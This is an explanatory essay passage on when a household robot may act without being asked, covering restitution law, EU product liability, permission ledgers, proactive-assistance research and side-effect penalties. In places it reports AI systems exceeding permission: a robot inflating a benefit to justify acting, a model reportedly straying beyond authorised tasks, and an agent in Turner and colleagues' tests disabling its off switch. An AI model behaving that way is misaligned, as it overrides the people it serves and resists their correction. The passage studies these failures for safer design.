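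American law has no general doctrine of this kind, but people who give some kinds of emergency help can recover payment through restitution, an action to recover a benefit that the other person would be unjustly enriched by keeping. CALI's *Restitution*, a lesson for law students, covers people who act for another when an emergency requires immediate action. McCamus's *The Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* traces the current Restatement to a 1937 work that first set out restitution as a subject of its own. Section 20 of the current Restatement covers professional services needed to protect somebody's life or health. Section 21 covers the protection of property, but only when it is reasonable to assume that the owner would want it, and the rescuer recovers the loss avoided or a reasonable charge, whichever is less.

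An older American treatise has stricter wording. According to its section *The Plaintiff An Appropriate Intervenor*, saving another's life is always dutiful, but saving their property may count as dutiful only if the danger is so imminent that the owner probably can't be told in time. Under *The Receipt Of Benefit By Defendant*, the owner must also have considered the property worth the cost of saving it. This test is useful for a robot, which might otherwise spend an hour gluing together a mug that Ben wanted to get rid of.

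A robot can't be a volunteer in any of these legal senses, since it is not a legal person and has no expenses to recover. The doctrines are still useful here because courts have spent a long time working out when unrequested help is welcome.

### Who answers for the robot's act

Ben can't sue the robot if it breaks the mug. In the European Union, he will usually do best to claim against its maker. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving that anyone was careless, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old rules cover only products from before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered a robot launched on that day. The Council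 of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

Damage includes personal injury, destruction of property and loss of private data, but not damage to the robot itself or to property used only for work. The directive also removes a €500 deductible on property claims (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), which matters for something as inexpensive as a mug. Ben must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A robot that drops crockery in ordinary use could well be defective. The directive deals much less well with a robot that acts without permission, because one that washes Ben's mug perfectly against his wishes has done nothing unsafe and so probably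 isn't defective.

Several provisions favour Ben. The court presumes a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence that it is obliged to disclose. One obvious thing to request is a log of what the robot did and with whose permission. The maker cannot reduce what it owes Ben by blaming Ana for setting the robot up badly, although Ben's own fault can count against him. Nor can it contract out of liability, for example through a tick-box in the app. It remains responsible for defects caused by software updates, or by missing safety updates, if these are within its control. If the maker is outside the EU, Ben can also claim from the importer.

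National law determines whether Ana, or a remote operator who was steering at the time, is also liable. The directive's effect depends on national law too, since each member state has to turn it into national rules by 9 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told German readers to expect the new rules on that date, but according to Januschewsky, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. A companion proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to sue over somebody's fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

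### The permission record

Compensation comes only after the mug is broken, so the robot needs something it can check before it acts. Tang and colleagues propose a permission record, which they call a ledger. It is a verifiable list of the actions the agent may take, the objects it may act on, the purpose, and when the permission expires. Ana and Ben's ledger might look like this:

| Granted by | Action | Objects | Purpose | Until |
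|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Wash | His mugs, once empty | Washing up | 31 January |
| Ana | Move within the kitchen | Her things on the table | Clearing the table | Tonight |
| Ana and Ben | Fill and boil | The kettle | Making hot drinks | Withdrawn by either |

The half-full mug matches none of the rows, so the robot may not empty it, move it or wash it. It can still ask.

The order of operations is the main point of the design. The robot first removes every option that the record doesn't permit and only then compares the value of what is left. Tang and colleagues write the set of remaining options as

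A_adm = { a : a ∈ A_perm(κ) and P(L(a) > H) ≤ ε }

Here κ is the permission record and A_perm(κ) is the set of actions it allows, which always includes staying silent. L(a) is the severe loss that action a might cause, H is the level at which that loss becomes unacceptable, and ε is the largest tolerable probability of the loss exceeding H. An action therefore needs both permission and a low enough risk of severe loss. Even if Ben has allowed the robot to carry his tea, it should not do so when the tea is scalding and a toddler is running around its feet.

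The alternative would be to treat a lack of permission as a penalty. Suppose the robot values a clear table at 3 points and subtracts 5 for acting without permission. It leaves the mug alone. But when Ana's parents are due in ten minutes, the robot raises the value of a clear table to 6 and pours Ben's tea down the sink. If permission is a filter instead, the robot won't act without it, however large it estimates the benefit to be.

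Only a grant, a change of scope or a withdrawal that the system has verified can change the record. If the robot asks about ten mugs on ten evenings and Ben says "yes, thanks" every time, it may become very confident that he likes his mugs washed, but it still has to ask about the eleventh. Tang and colleagues keep the robot's beliefs about what Ben would permit separate from what he has permitted, and those beliefs can never substitute for his permission. Tan and colleagues' robot has the opposite default and may do anything that no rule forbids.

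Asking every time would be tedious, but the robot can ask Ben, "Shall I always wash your empty mugs?" If he says yes, the robot has general permission. His ten earlier answers didn't give it that, because each was about one mug and he might have had a reason for each.

The word "verified" is the weak spot, because the model allows for a verification procedure but designers have to supply it, which is hard in a kitchen. The robot would need to recognise who is speaking, check that this person has authority over the object, and repeat the terms so that the person can correct them. It must not treat a voice from the television as permission, and it should not accept an unsupported "that's mine", like the one Baxter acted on.

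### When there is no time to ask

The best argument for a strict filter is that a capable agent can find a reason for almost anything. It sometimes overestimates the benefit of an option, and because it picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to pick the ones it has overestimated. A filter works however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. Ben can also learn what the robot won't do by reading the record, which he couldn't learn by reading a set of weights.

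Suppose Ana has gone out and left a pan of oil heating while Ben is asleep. Nobody has ever given the robot permission to touch the hob. The robot can shout, and a safety protocol may require it to, but if Ben sleeps through the noise, a strict filter still stops it from turning off the hob, even if the kitchen catches fire.

The obvious reply is a narrow exception for emergencies, and the legal doctrines supply most of its terms. The robot could act without permission if all of these hold:

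1. Serious harm is about to happen.
2. The robot can't reach anyone with authority to decide in time.
3. It has no reason to believe that the owner would refuse.
4. It takes the smallest step that prevents the harm, and prefers one that somebody can undo.
5. It reports what it did at once, and does nothing further until somebody decides.

The exception's requirements that the need be imminent and that giving notice be impossible are based on the American treatise. Its consideration of how the owner would likely answer is based on Simons, and its duty to report and wait is based on section 681 of the German code.

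| Situation | Does the exception apply? | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Oil smoking on the hob, Ben doesn't wake | Yes | Turn off the hob and keep calling him |
| Cat about to knock Ben's tea onto Ana's laptop, nobody home | Yes | Move the mug away, with the tea still in it |
| Mould in a mug while Ben is abroad | No, he can answer a message | Send the message |
| Ben setting fire to brandy in a pan on purpose | No, he is standing there | Ask or warn him |

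The exception handles these cases well, but I chose the facts in them, and a real robot has to establish the facts itself. To decide that harm is "about to happen", it must use the same judgement that the filter was meant to make unnecessary. A robot that has the goal of clearing the table need only classify the mug as a hazard. Designers can make that harder by tying the exception to a separate signal, such as a smoke alarm or a leak sensor, and limiting it to a few actions like switching off, closing, moving away and calling for help. The list should never include emptying things or throwing them away.

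Better still, the robot could show Ana and Ben the list on its first day and ask them to approve it. "If the smoke alarm sounds and nobody answers within 20 seconds, turn off the hob" then becomes an ordinary conditional entry in the permission record, and the filter needs no exception. For emergencies nobody thought of, the wider exception should stay where somebody's life is in danger. Where only property is at stake, losing some of it is probably acceptable if it means the robot can't reason its way into acting without permission. The New Jersey Courts' *Samolyk v. Berthe* supports drawing the line there. The claimant had been hurt while trying to save a neighbour's dog, and the court declined to give property the same protection as human life. However, the case was about compensation for a rescuer, not permission to interfere.

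Liability law may discourage makers from building robots that help when they should. The leniency of section 680 is for volunteers, and a maker sued under the EU directive gets no equivalent. The maker may have to pay if its robot breaks something during a rescue, and it avoids this risk if the robot does nothing. However, one provision requires courts to take into account a product's failure to prevent damage when that is its very purpose. This would apply to a robot sold as a fire guard, but perhaps not to one sold to wash dishes.

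### What developers have written down

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models is mainly about software. Under it, when Claude won't do all of a task, it may do part of it or suggest a safer route, but it should not do something else that nobody requested. Claude should also avoid high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it answers to have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. Their presumed will can therefore rule an action out, but it doesn't by itself authorise one.

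The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer to a permission record. An assistant that works on its own should stay within an agreed scope, which sets out the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as time or money spent) and the points at which it must stop for approval. The scope also has a time limit, after which work stops unless somebody renews it. A household version would also need to list whose things the robot may touch, because a person who uses a software agent usually has authority over the files it works on, but Ana doesn't have authority over Ben's mug.

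Google DeepMind's rules are the only ones of the three written for robots. In AutoRT (2024), a language model proposed tasks for a robot based on images from its camera. This is a rare case of a developer writing rules for a machine that generates its own tasks. The "robot constitution" used to screen the proposals began with a version of Asimov's laws. It ruled out tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects, and anything beyond the abilities of a robot with one arm. It had no rule about ownership, so a task involving a mug of cold tea would have passed every check.

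Written rules don't guarantee compliance. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the model had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

### Widening permission and taking it back

Nobody can write a complete permission record on the first day. Tang and colleagues suggest tiers that separate reading, drafting, reversible changes, communication with outsiders and irreversible commitments. In a kitchen, these might become looking, suggesting, moving things within sight, washing and emptying, and throwing or giving things away. Ben could start the robot on suggestions, let it move his things after a couple of weeks, and never allow it to throw anything out. If the robot moves mugs well, it can use that record to request the next tier, but it should not move up without his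 permission. Even with full permission, the robot can ask before acting whenever it is unsure.

Permissions should also expire. Ben may have agreed to let the robot wash his mugs only because he was busy in January. If the permission has an expiry date, the robot has to ask him again, even if he has forgotten that he agreed.

Taking permission back should be easier than giving it. In McQuiggan v. Boy Scouts of America, another case in Geisinger's list, a Maryland court held that apparent willingness can count as consent until the person clearly withdraws it. A robot should respond to unclear withdrawals too. If it hears something that might have been "stop", it should pause and check, which takes only a few seconds. This is consistent with the strict rule about verification. An unverified "stop" from a guest can't change the record, but the robot is always allowed to stay still, so it can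 halt immediately and find out afterwards whether Ben wants the entry removed.

The robot has to stop safely as well as quickly. If Ben calls out while it is holding his mug under the tap, it should turn off the water, put the mug down and let go gently. It may already have poured out his tea, which is a good reason to ask before it starts.

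## Predicting what a person will need

Suppose Ben has added a line to the permission record that lets the robot wash any mug he has finished with, even if it still has tea in it. Each evening, the robot still has to work out whether he has finished.

### Reading intentions and forecasting trouble

A robot can find an unstated need in two main ways. One is to infer a person's present goal from what they have done so far, then help with the remaining steps. If Ben is carrying plates to the sink, he is probably clearing up, and the mug may be next. The other is to forecast what will happen if the robot does nothing, and look for work it could take over or trouble it could prevent. Ben may wash his mug at ten most evenings, a job the robot could do for him, or he may be leaving for the weekend, and the tea could be mouldy by the time he is back.

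In *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, Buyukgoz and colleagues built one system of each kind and ran both through the same simulated morning. The intention-reading system has a list of four goals: going hiking, taking the dog for a walk, watching TV and reading a book. Hiking requires a backpack, a compass, a water bottle and the person being outdoors. A planning program finds the shortest sequence of steps to each goal, and the system assumes that the person is pursuing the goal with the fewest steps left. At breakfast all four goals are four steps away, so it infers nothing. When the person picks up the backpack, hiking is three steps away, and the robot fetches the water bottle. But the system can easily confuse goals that share steps. Watching TV and reading both call for tea and sugar, so a person who has fetched them is two steps from either goal, and the robot can't tell which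 one they have in mind.

The forecaster ignores intentions. It has a model of how the home and the weather may develop without the robot, and a desirability score between 0 and 1 for every state. Breakfast scores 1, dirty dishes 0.6, being out in the rain 0.4 and being out in hail 0. For an action the robot could take now, the strength of the case for acting is

min(1 − Des(s), Bnf(a, s))

Here Des(s) is the desirability of the present state s, and Bnf(a, s) is the desirability of the worst state that action a might lead to. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two, a strong case for acting needs both a real problem and a remedy that works. Other versions of the formula use states one or two steps ahead.

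With intention reading alone, the robot fetched the bottle and then told the person they were ready to leave, even though rain or hail was on the way. With forecasting alone, it chose to clean the dishes and warn about the weather but didn't help with the packing. The combined system fetched the bottle and then gave the warning, which scored 0.6, while announcing that everything was ready scored 0.5.

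Buyukgoz and colleagues present this early work as an illustration rather than a systematic evaluation. They used typed text in place of sensors and motors, and supplied the goals, the weather model and the scores themselves. They point out that a lower score for dirty dishes would have made the robot clean up instead of fetching the bottle. In a real flat, somebody would have to choose a score for a mug of cold tea, and Ana and Ben would probably disagree about it.

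### Learning one household's routine

A robot can do without some of this hand-written knowledge if it watches what people do every day. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) describe a home as a list of objects and their locations, updated every ten minutes. They trained a graph neural network, which works on things and the links between them, to predict the next arrangement. The robot then moves the objects to their predicted places before the person does. Existing long-term records of home life didn't track objects, so the researchers created a simulated dataset called HOMER. They asked 21 online workers when they usually did each activity and 23 people how they did it, then sampled from the answers to simulate more than 50 days in each of five households.

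*Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) presents SLaTe-PRO, a system that also uses what has already happened that day, because someone who had breakfast a few hours ago is unlikely to have it again. The researchers tested it on HOMER+, a revised version of the HOMER dataset with three households whose residents have more varied routines, such as eating cereal on some days and oatmeal on others.

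They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the robot's predicted moves that are correct, and recall is the share of the person's actual moves that the robot predicted. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If Ben moves 60 things in a day and the robot predicts 40 moves, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6.

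SLaTe-PRO scored 0.57 overall. It scored 0.97 on toothpaste, which one simulated resident used at almost the same time every day, and 0.43 on objects from activities whose starting time varied by more than an hour. For many of the less regular choices, Patel and colleagues found no cue in the data that any model could have used. They therefore let the robot ask questions such as "will you have cereal for breakfast today?". It asked before about 18% of its predictions, which raised the score on irregular activities to 0.49 and the overall score to 0.60. The gain was small even though the simulation always answered correctly.

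People also differ in what they mean by the same action. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* that one person who sets out a mug wants coffee and another hot water for tea. Their robot keeps a written memory of one person's routine, divided into phases such as preparing a meal and eating it, with cues for help in each. A vision-language model rewrites this memory every night from the day's video. Over five days of a single breakfast-and-desk routine, the delay before the system predicted the right help fell from about five seconds to one. Compared with the cautious systems without a memory, though, it more often predicted help when none was needed. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead predicts the activity first, then chooses only among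 the objects that usually go with it.

### When the routine changes

All of these systems rely on future days resembling past ones. *STREAK* (Bartoli, Doğan and Leite, 2024) presents a network designed for homes where they don't. Training on a new household penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier households, and it reuses a small set of typical past examples. This reduced forgetting as the network moved from household to household.

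Old routines can also come back. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates a resident who falls ill for ten days, recovers and falls ill again. Nobody tells the robot about the illness, and it has to find objects by looking in up to three rooms. One method remembers every room where an object has been, latest first. For objects that the illness moved to another room, its rate of choosing the right room first fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but only 31 on the first day of the second. For a language model that kept only written notes, the rate fell by 51 points and then 48, so it had retained almost nothing useful from the first illness. Its notes recorded where things had gone but not that anyone was sick. The simulation covered only three households, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain,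 though the direction is fairly convincing.

The agent should keep the raw sightings as well as the summary, though the sightings are a more intrusive record than a few notes about cups.

### How GAP works

GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning), which Patel and Chernova published in September 2026, combines goal inference with routine prediction. The system receives a log of object moves, with entries like "08:40, bowl, table to sink", but no images or sound.

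First, a language model (gpt-4o-mini) turns the log into goals. At the end of a day, it divides the moves into episodes and names each one, reusing an existing name where it can. It may merge two goals or rename one, for example widening "cereal for breakfast" to include oatmeal when that appears in the log. It may leave a stray move unassigned, such as putting away a book in the middle of washing up. Earlier systems that infer goals need a person to list the goals and label past actions, so this step saves a lot of work.

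Next, GAP builds a task graph for each goal. Each point in the graph is a move, such as "mug to sink", stored with how often it happens and how long after the start of the goal it happens. The links between points give the probability that one move follows another. If Ben usually clears the plates first and the mug second, the link from plates to mug will have a high probability.

During the day, GAP tracks which goals are under way with a particle filter, which estimates something that can't be observed directly by keeping many guesses, called particles. When new evidence arrives, the filter gives more weight to the guesses that made the evidence likely, and from time to time it replaces poor guesses with copies of good ones. The share of particles that agree on something estimates its probability. GAP uses 1,000 particles, and each holds up to three goals in progress, the last step completed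 in each goal, and the goals of the day so far.

Suppose 500 particles represent Ben clearing up and 500 represent him settling down to read. He then carries a plate to the sink, which is common when clearing up and rare when reading. After the update, perhaps 900 particles represent clearing up. If the mug follows the plate 80% of the time in that graph, the robot can estimate the chance that the mug goes to the sink next as roughly 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The filter also includes the possibility that moving the plate is part of a new goal or of no goal at all. If the robot moves the mug and Ben puts it straight back, the particles in which this step was marked as done lose weight.

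The particle filter covers only goals that Ben has already started. To predict his next goal and when it will come, GAP uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The transformer's input is the sequence of goals with their start and end times. The robot could then get a mug out before Ben starts making his evening tea.

Finally, a planner collects possible moves from both sources and rates each one on three things besides its probability:

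- **Preconditions.** If the person normally moves the same object somewhere else first, the robot should wait for that.
- **Lead time.** The robot shouldn't act too far ahead. The limit starts at 30 minutes for each kind of move, lengthens slightly after a success and shortens by twice as much after a failure.
- **Past acceptance.** The planner favours placements that the person has built on before, and for a short while it avoids repeating one they have just rejected.

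The lead-time rule settles at the researchers' target, where about a third of the moves fail. That failure rate may be reasonable for a cereal box, but it would be far too high for a cup of tea.

### A test in which the person reacts

Researchers had evaluated the earlier systems by replay, comparing the robot's predictions with a fixed recording of what people did, so a wrong move never changed what happened next. Patel and Chernova instead ran a closed-loop test, in which the robot's moves change a simulated home and the simulated person deals with the result.

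The researchers used the three HOMER+ households in VirtualHome, a household simulator. They retrained each system every five days on everything that had happened so far, including the robot's own moves. They simulated the person in two ways. The scripted user follows the HOMER+ schedule, skips anything the robot has already done, and fetches objects from wherever the robot has left them. The other user is gpt-4o-mini. When the robot makes a move that doesn't match the person's next move for that object, the model reads the day's history and the plan for the next two hours, then accepts the move, undoes it, or redirects the object to where the person will need it.

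The baseline is the recorded schedule, which shows what the person would have done without a robot. Net actions saved are the moves the person no longer has to make, minus the extra moves they make to undo the robot's work. Perturbed actions are planned moves that became harder because the robot had put something in the wrong place. Both are percentages of baseline moves. For F1, a move the person skipped counts as a success, a robot move the person undid or corrected counts as a false alarm, and a move the person made as usual counts as a miss.

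| F1 score | Replay | Language-model user | Scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | 0.296 |
| Plainly prompted language model | – | 0.076 | 0.310 |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 0.452 |
| Oracle | – | 0.617 | 0.651 |

The plainly prompted model, again gpt-4o-mini, predicted the next moves from up to two weeks of logs without any of GAP's methods. The oracle is given every future move and acts one ten-minute step ahead.

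Part of SLaTe-PRO's fall from 0.634 to 0.216 comes from a lower maximum score. A perfect predictor would score 1 in the replay, but even the oracle scores only 0.617 with the language-model user, because it can't get ahead of several moves that fall within the same ten minutes. SLaTe-PRO still reached about a third of the oracle's score. STREAK's drop to 0.002 is too large for the lower maximum to explain.

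The effect on the person's workload is easier to interpret.

| | Net saved, language-model user | Perturbed, language-model user | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Plainly prompted language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
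| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

A net saving of −174.5% means somebody who would have made 100 moves without a robot made about 275 with one. STREAK did nearly as badly, even though the researchers limited it to two actions per step to keep it under control. GAP saved the most work of any system except the oracle, and its results varied little between households. It achieved about 40% of the oracle's saving with the language-model user.

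GAP was better at helping with a goal in progress than at preparing for a later one. With the language-model user, 62% of its moves for current goals were right, compared with 53% for future goals. Moves for future goals made up about a quarter of everything it did.

### How mistakes multiply

A model trained on people living alone has seen only homes that people arranged. Once the robot puts a bowl in the wrong cupboard, the home no longer looks like the training data, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong too. The robot then retrains on a log that contains its own mistakes and the person's corrections. If it takes Ben's tea to the sink every evening and he fetches it back, the log will show the mug going to the sink and back at nine o'clock, as if that were the household's routine.

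Patel and Chernova give a simple mathematical version in which the robot starts with a probability ε₀ of erring at each step, and every error raises that probability by k. After (1 − ε₀)/k errors, the probability reaches 1 and the robot is wrong every time. If it starts at 10% and each error adds one percentage point, this takes 90 errors. Their bound gives a 95% chance that the robot reaches this point within about 1,350 steps, which is less than two weeks if steps last ten minutes and run from six in the morning to midnight each day. The proof assumes that errors only accumulate, but Ben can put the bowl back. It shows how a collapse could happen, though real homes may not behave this way.

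The experiments roughly show how much each part of the loop matters. In one variant with the scripted user, the robots only watched until the last five days, so their training data contained no robot moves. SLaTe-PRO's F1 was 0.345 in this variant, compared with 0.634 in replay and 0.264 in the full test. Much of the drop from replay therefore appeared as soon as the robots began to act, although the change of scale accounts for some of it. Retraining on mixed data lowered the score somewhat further.

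Removing rejected robot moves from the training data, leaving only the person's own moves and the ones they accepted, made the results worse. With the scripted user, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed actions rose by 19.1. The researchers attribute this to the cleaned data resembling the real home even less, since the robot will go on making mistakes and the model has no examples of what people do after one. They didn't test this directly, but STREAK's results fit it. STREAK saved 0.4% of actions when trained only on days without robot moves, against 20.3% when its training data included robot moves.

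GAP keeps the rejected moves and learns from them through its acceptance scores and lead times. Changes in the home also affect it less because a task graph doesn't depend on who completed a step. If the robot has put the bowl on the table, the next step in making breakfast is still the cereal.

Replay can also mislead because good help changes what people want to do. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy person makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may use the spare time to make an omelette instead, which a robot trained on the old breakfast won't expect. Their simulated user can bring a planned goal forward but can't adopt a new one, so the experiment doesn't measure this effect.

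### How far to trust the numbers

The results depend heavily on the choice of simulated person. STREAK and the plainly prompted model each saved about 20% of actions with the scripted user but added more than 150% with the language-model user. Real people might behave like either or like neither. The instructions to gpt-4o-mini were also somewhat contradictory. They told it to minimise its own effort and to undo a move only if leaving the object would be harmful or if it had no foreseeable use for the object, but two of the worked examples show it leaving an object it had no plans to use. The net savings depend on how often it chose to undo moves, so the exact figures deserve little weight. GAP did come out ahead with both users.

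gpt-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. Its −174.5% shows that general knowledge of homes did not rescue a weak model that acted on every guess, but it says little about the much stronger models of late 2026.

The robot could only move objects from one place to another. It couldn't pour, wash or break anything, and the system didn't distinguish between Ana's things and Ben's. The system counted every move by a person as the same amount of effort, except that a perturbed action took an unspecified amount more. The robot therefore saved a person as much effort by carrying a spoon as by carrying a full cooking pot. The robot's own moves counted as no effort.

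### What Ben will do and what he wants done

A robot could predict Ben's behaviour perfectly and still not know whether he wants its help. The routine predictors estimate the probability that Ben will move the mug to the sink, while the need probability is the chance that he wants the robot to move it. If the robot is 90% sure that he will move the mug, and thinks he would welcome help with half of such jobs, it should put the need probability at 0.45. How high the need probability must be before the robot acts is a separate decision.

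Replay scoring can hide this difference. Suppose Ben plans to drink his tea and take the mug to the sink at half past nine. At five past nine the robot carries it there, still half full. SLaTe-PRO's evaluation would record a correct prediction, since the mug did go to the sink within the next 30 minutes. GAP might make the same mistake, because its precondition check looks for earlier moves of the same object, and a mug that Ben drinks from and puts back on the table leaves no entry in a log of moves. GAP would have to learn from Ben bringing the mug back a few times. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that SLaTe-PRO doesn't represent the state of an object, such as whether a plate is clean or dirty, so it can't represent whether the mug is empty, which is most of what the robot needs to know before moving it.

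People may also want to do a job themselves. Ben might like washing up while he listens to the radio, or might not trust a robot with his grandmother's cup. GAP's record of past acceptance reflects some of these preferences, but accepting help is weak evidence of wanting it. If the robot leaves the mug in the sink and Ben doesn't fetch it back, he may be pleased, or he may have wanted the rest of his lukewarm tea but not enough to go and get it.

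The opposite error is to overlook help that people want with things they never do. Neither Ana nor Ben has ever descaled the kettle, so a robot couldn't learn from a log of their habits to offer to do it. Someone who can no longer bend down to clean under the sofa would have the same problem, and may need the help more. Patel and Chernova's theory gives a robot credit for achieving a goal that would otherwise go unmet, but their experiment measures almost only the work saved on the existing schedule. The forecaster in *Two ways to make your robot proactive* could identify that the kettle needs descaling, but only if someone had specified that limescale is undesirable.

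A robot can close part of this gap by asking people whether they would like it to do a task for them. SLaTe-PRO instead asks what they are going to do, which is less informative about what the robot should do.

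## Measuring and limiting side effects

Even if the robot is right that Ben wants his mug washed, it can knock over a vase on the way to the sink, splash Ana's letters, or put the clean mug on a shelf Ben can't reach. These are side effects, changes that the task did not require and that someone may mind.

### Why nobody can write the full list

Ana could tell the robot not to break the vase, but she would also have to mention the letters, the dough rising by the radiator, and the chess game that she and Ben have left half finished. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues relate this to the frame problem, an old AI puzzle about how to specify everything that an action does *not* change. Designers usually add a penalty after each mishap, which does nothing to prevent mishaps they haven't anticipated. In *Preferences Implicit in the State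 of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that people also easily forget these preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them.

Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty that would cover whatever the list omits. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the robot this reward at each step:

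r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task when the robot takes action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the state that results. The function d measures how far s_{t+1} differs from the baseline state s′_{t+1}, and β scales the penalty for that difference. A suitable β makes the penalty large enough to outweigh the second or two that a robot saves by walking through a vase, but small enough that the robot will still break eggs to make an omelette.

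### Two ways to measure the damage

The simplest choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Even a harmless irreversible action, such as cracking an egg to cook it, would leave the robot with no reason to avoid damaging the rest of the kitchen.

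Relative reachability instead counts how many states the robot can no longer reach, or can reach less easily:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state s in S. R(x; y) is how easily the robot can get from state x to state y. If the environment is deterministic, R(x; y) equals γ_r^n, where n is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ_r is 1, R is 1 for any state the robot can eventually reach and 0 for any it can't. Taking the maximum with 0 means that the sum counts only losses in reachability.

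Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and the penalty depends on how much an action changes its ability to pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

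Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the robot could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. R is the ordinary task reward, λ sets how cautious the robot is, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), used so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

The auxiliary goals don't have to relate to what people want. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random for each trial, and as few as five were enough. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves an intact vase, so even a few random goals are likely to include one that is affected.

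### A vase on a small grid

Suppose the robot stands in square A and has to get to C. A vase fills B, and the robot breaks it by entering.

| A (robot) | B (vase) | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The direct route takes two moves, and the way round through D, E and F takes four.

A state consists of the robot's square and the condition of the vase. The robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. From A, with the vase intact, it can reach all 11. If it steps into B, it can never return to the five states with an intact vase, so with γ_r = 1 the relative reachability penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Going around has no penalty. If the robot loses one point per move and receives the penalty once, it goes around when β × 5/11 is greater than the two points lost on the extra moves, which requires a β above 4.4.

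For attainable utility, we can use two auxiliary goals, watering the flowers in the vase (possible from A, C or E) and standing in F. A goal n moves away is worth 0.9^n. If the robot does nothing in A, watering is worth 1 and standing in F is worth 0.729, so Scale, their sum, is 1.729. If it steps into B, watering drops to 0 and standing in F rises to 0.81. The penalty is 1 + 0.081, or 0.63 after dividing by Scale. If it steps into D, watering drops to 0.9 and standing in F rises to 0.81, so the scaled penalty is (0.1 + 0.081)/1.729, or 0.10.

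| Penalty | Through the vase | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, whole route | 0.45 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, first step | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Attainable utility, whole route | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Going round gets a lower penalty under both measures, but attainable utility also penalises the careful robot for moving at all. Most of that penalty comes from the discount factor of 0.9. With the 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty would be 0.004 for the step into D and still about 0.5 for the step into B.

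The robot is penalised even for becoming better able to do something, as it does here by getting closer to F, to discourage it from interfering with its off switch. A robot that is switched off can't pursue any goal, so if Ana is about to switch it off, stopping her would increase what it can attain. A penalty on losses alone would let it stop her without penalty. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a version that penalised only losses did disable its off switch. However, penalising gains also makes it harder for the robot to improve anything, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

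### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the state of the home when the robot started. This works as long as only the robot changes anything. But if Ana picks up a sandwich, a robot using this baseline has a reason to take it from her, because once she eats it, the home can't return to a state in which the sandwich exists. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a customer. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to remove the sushi before the customer could eat it.

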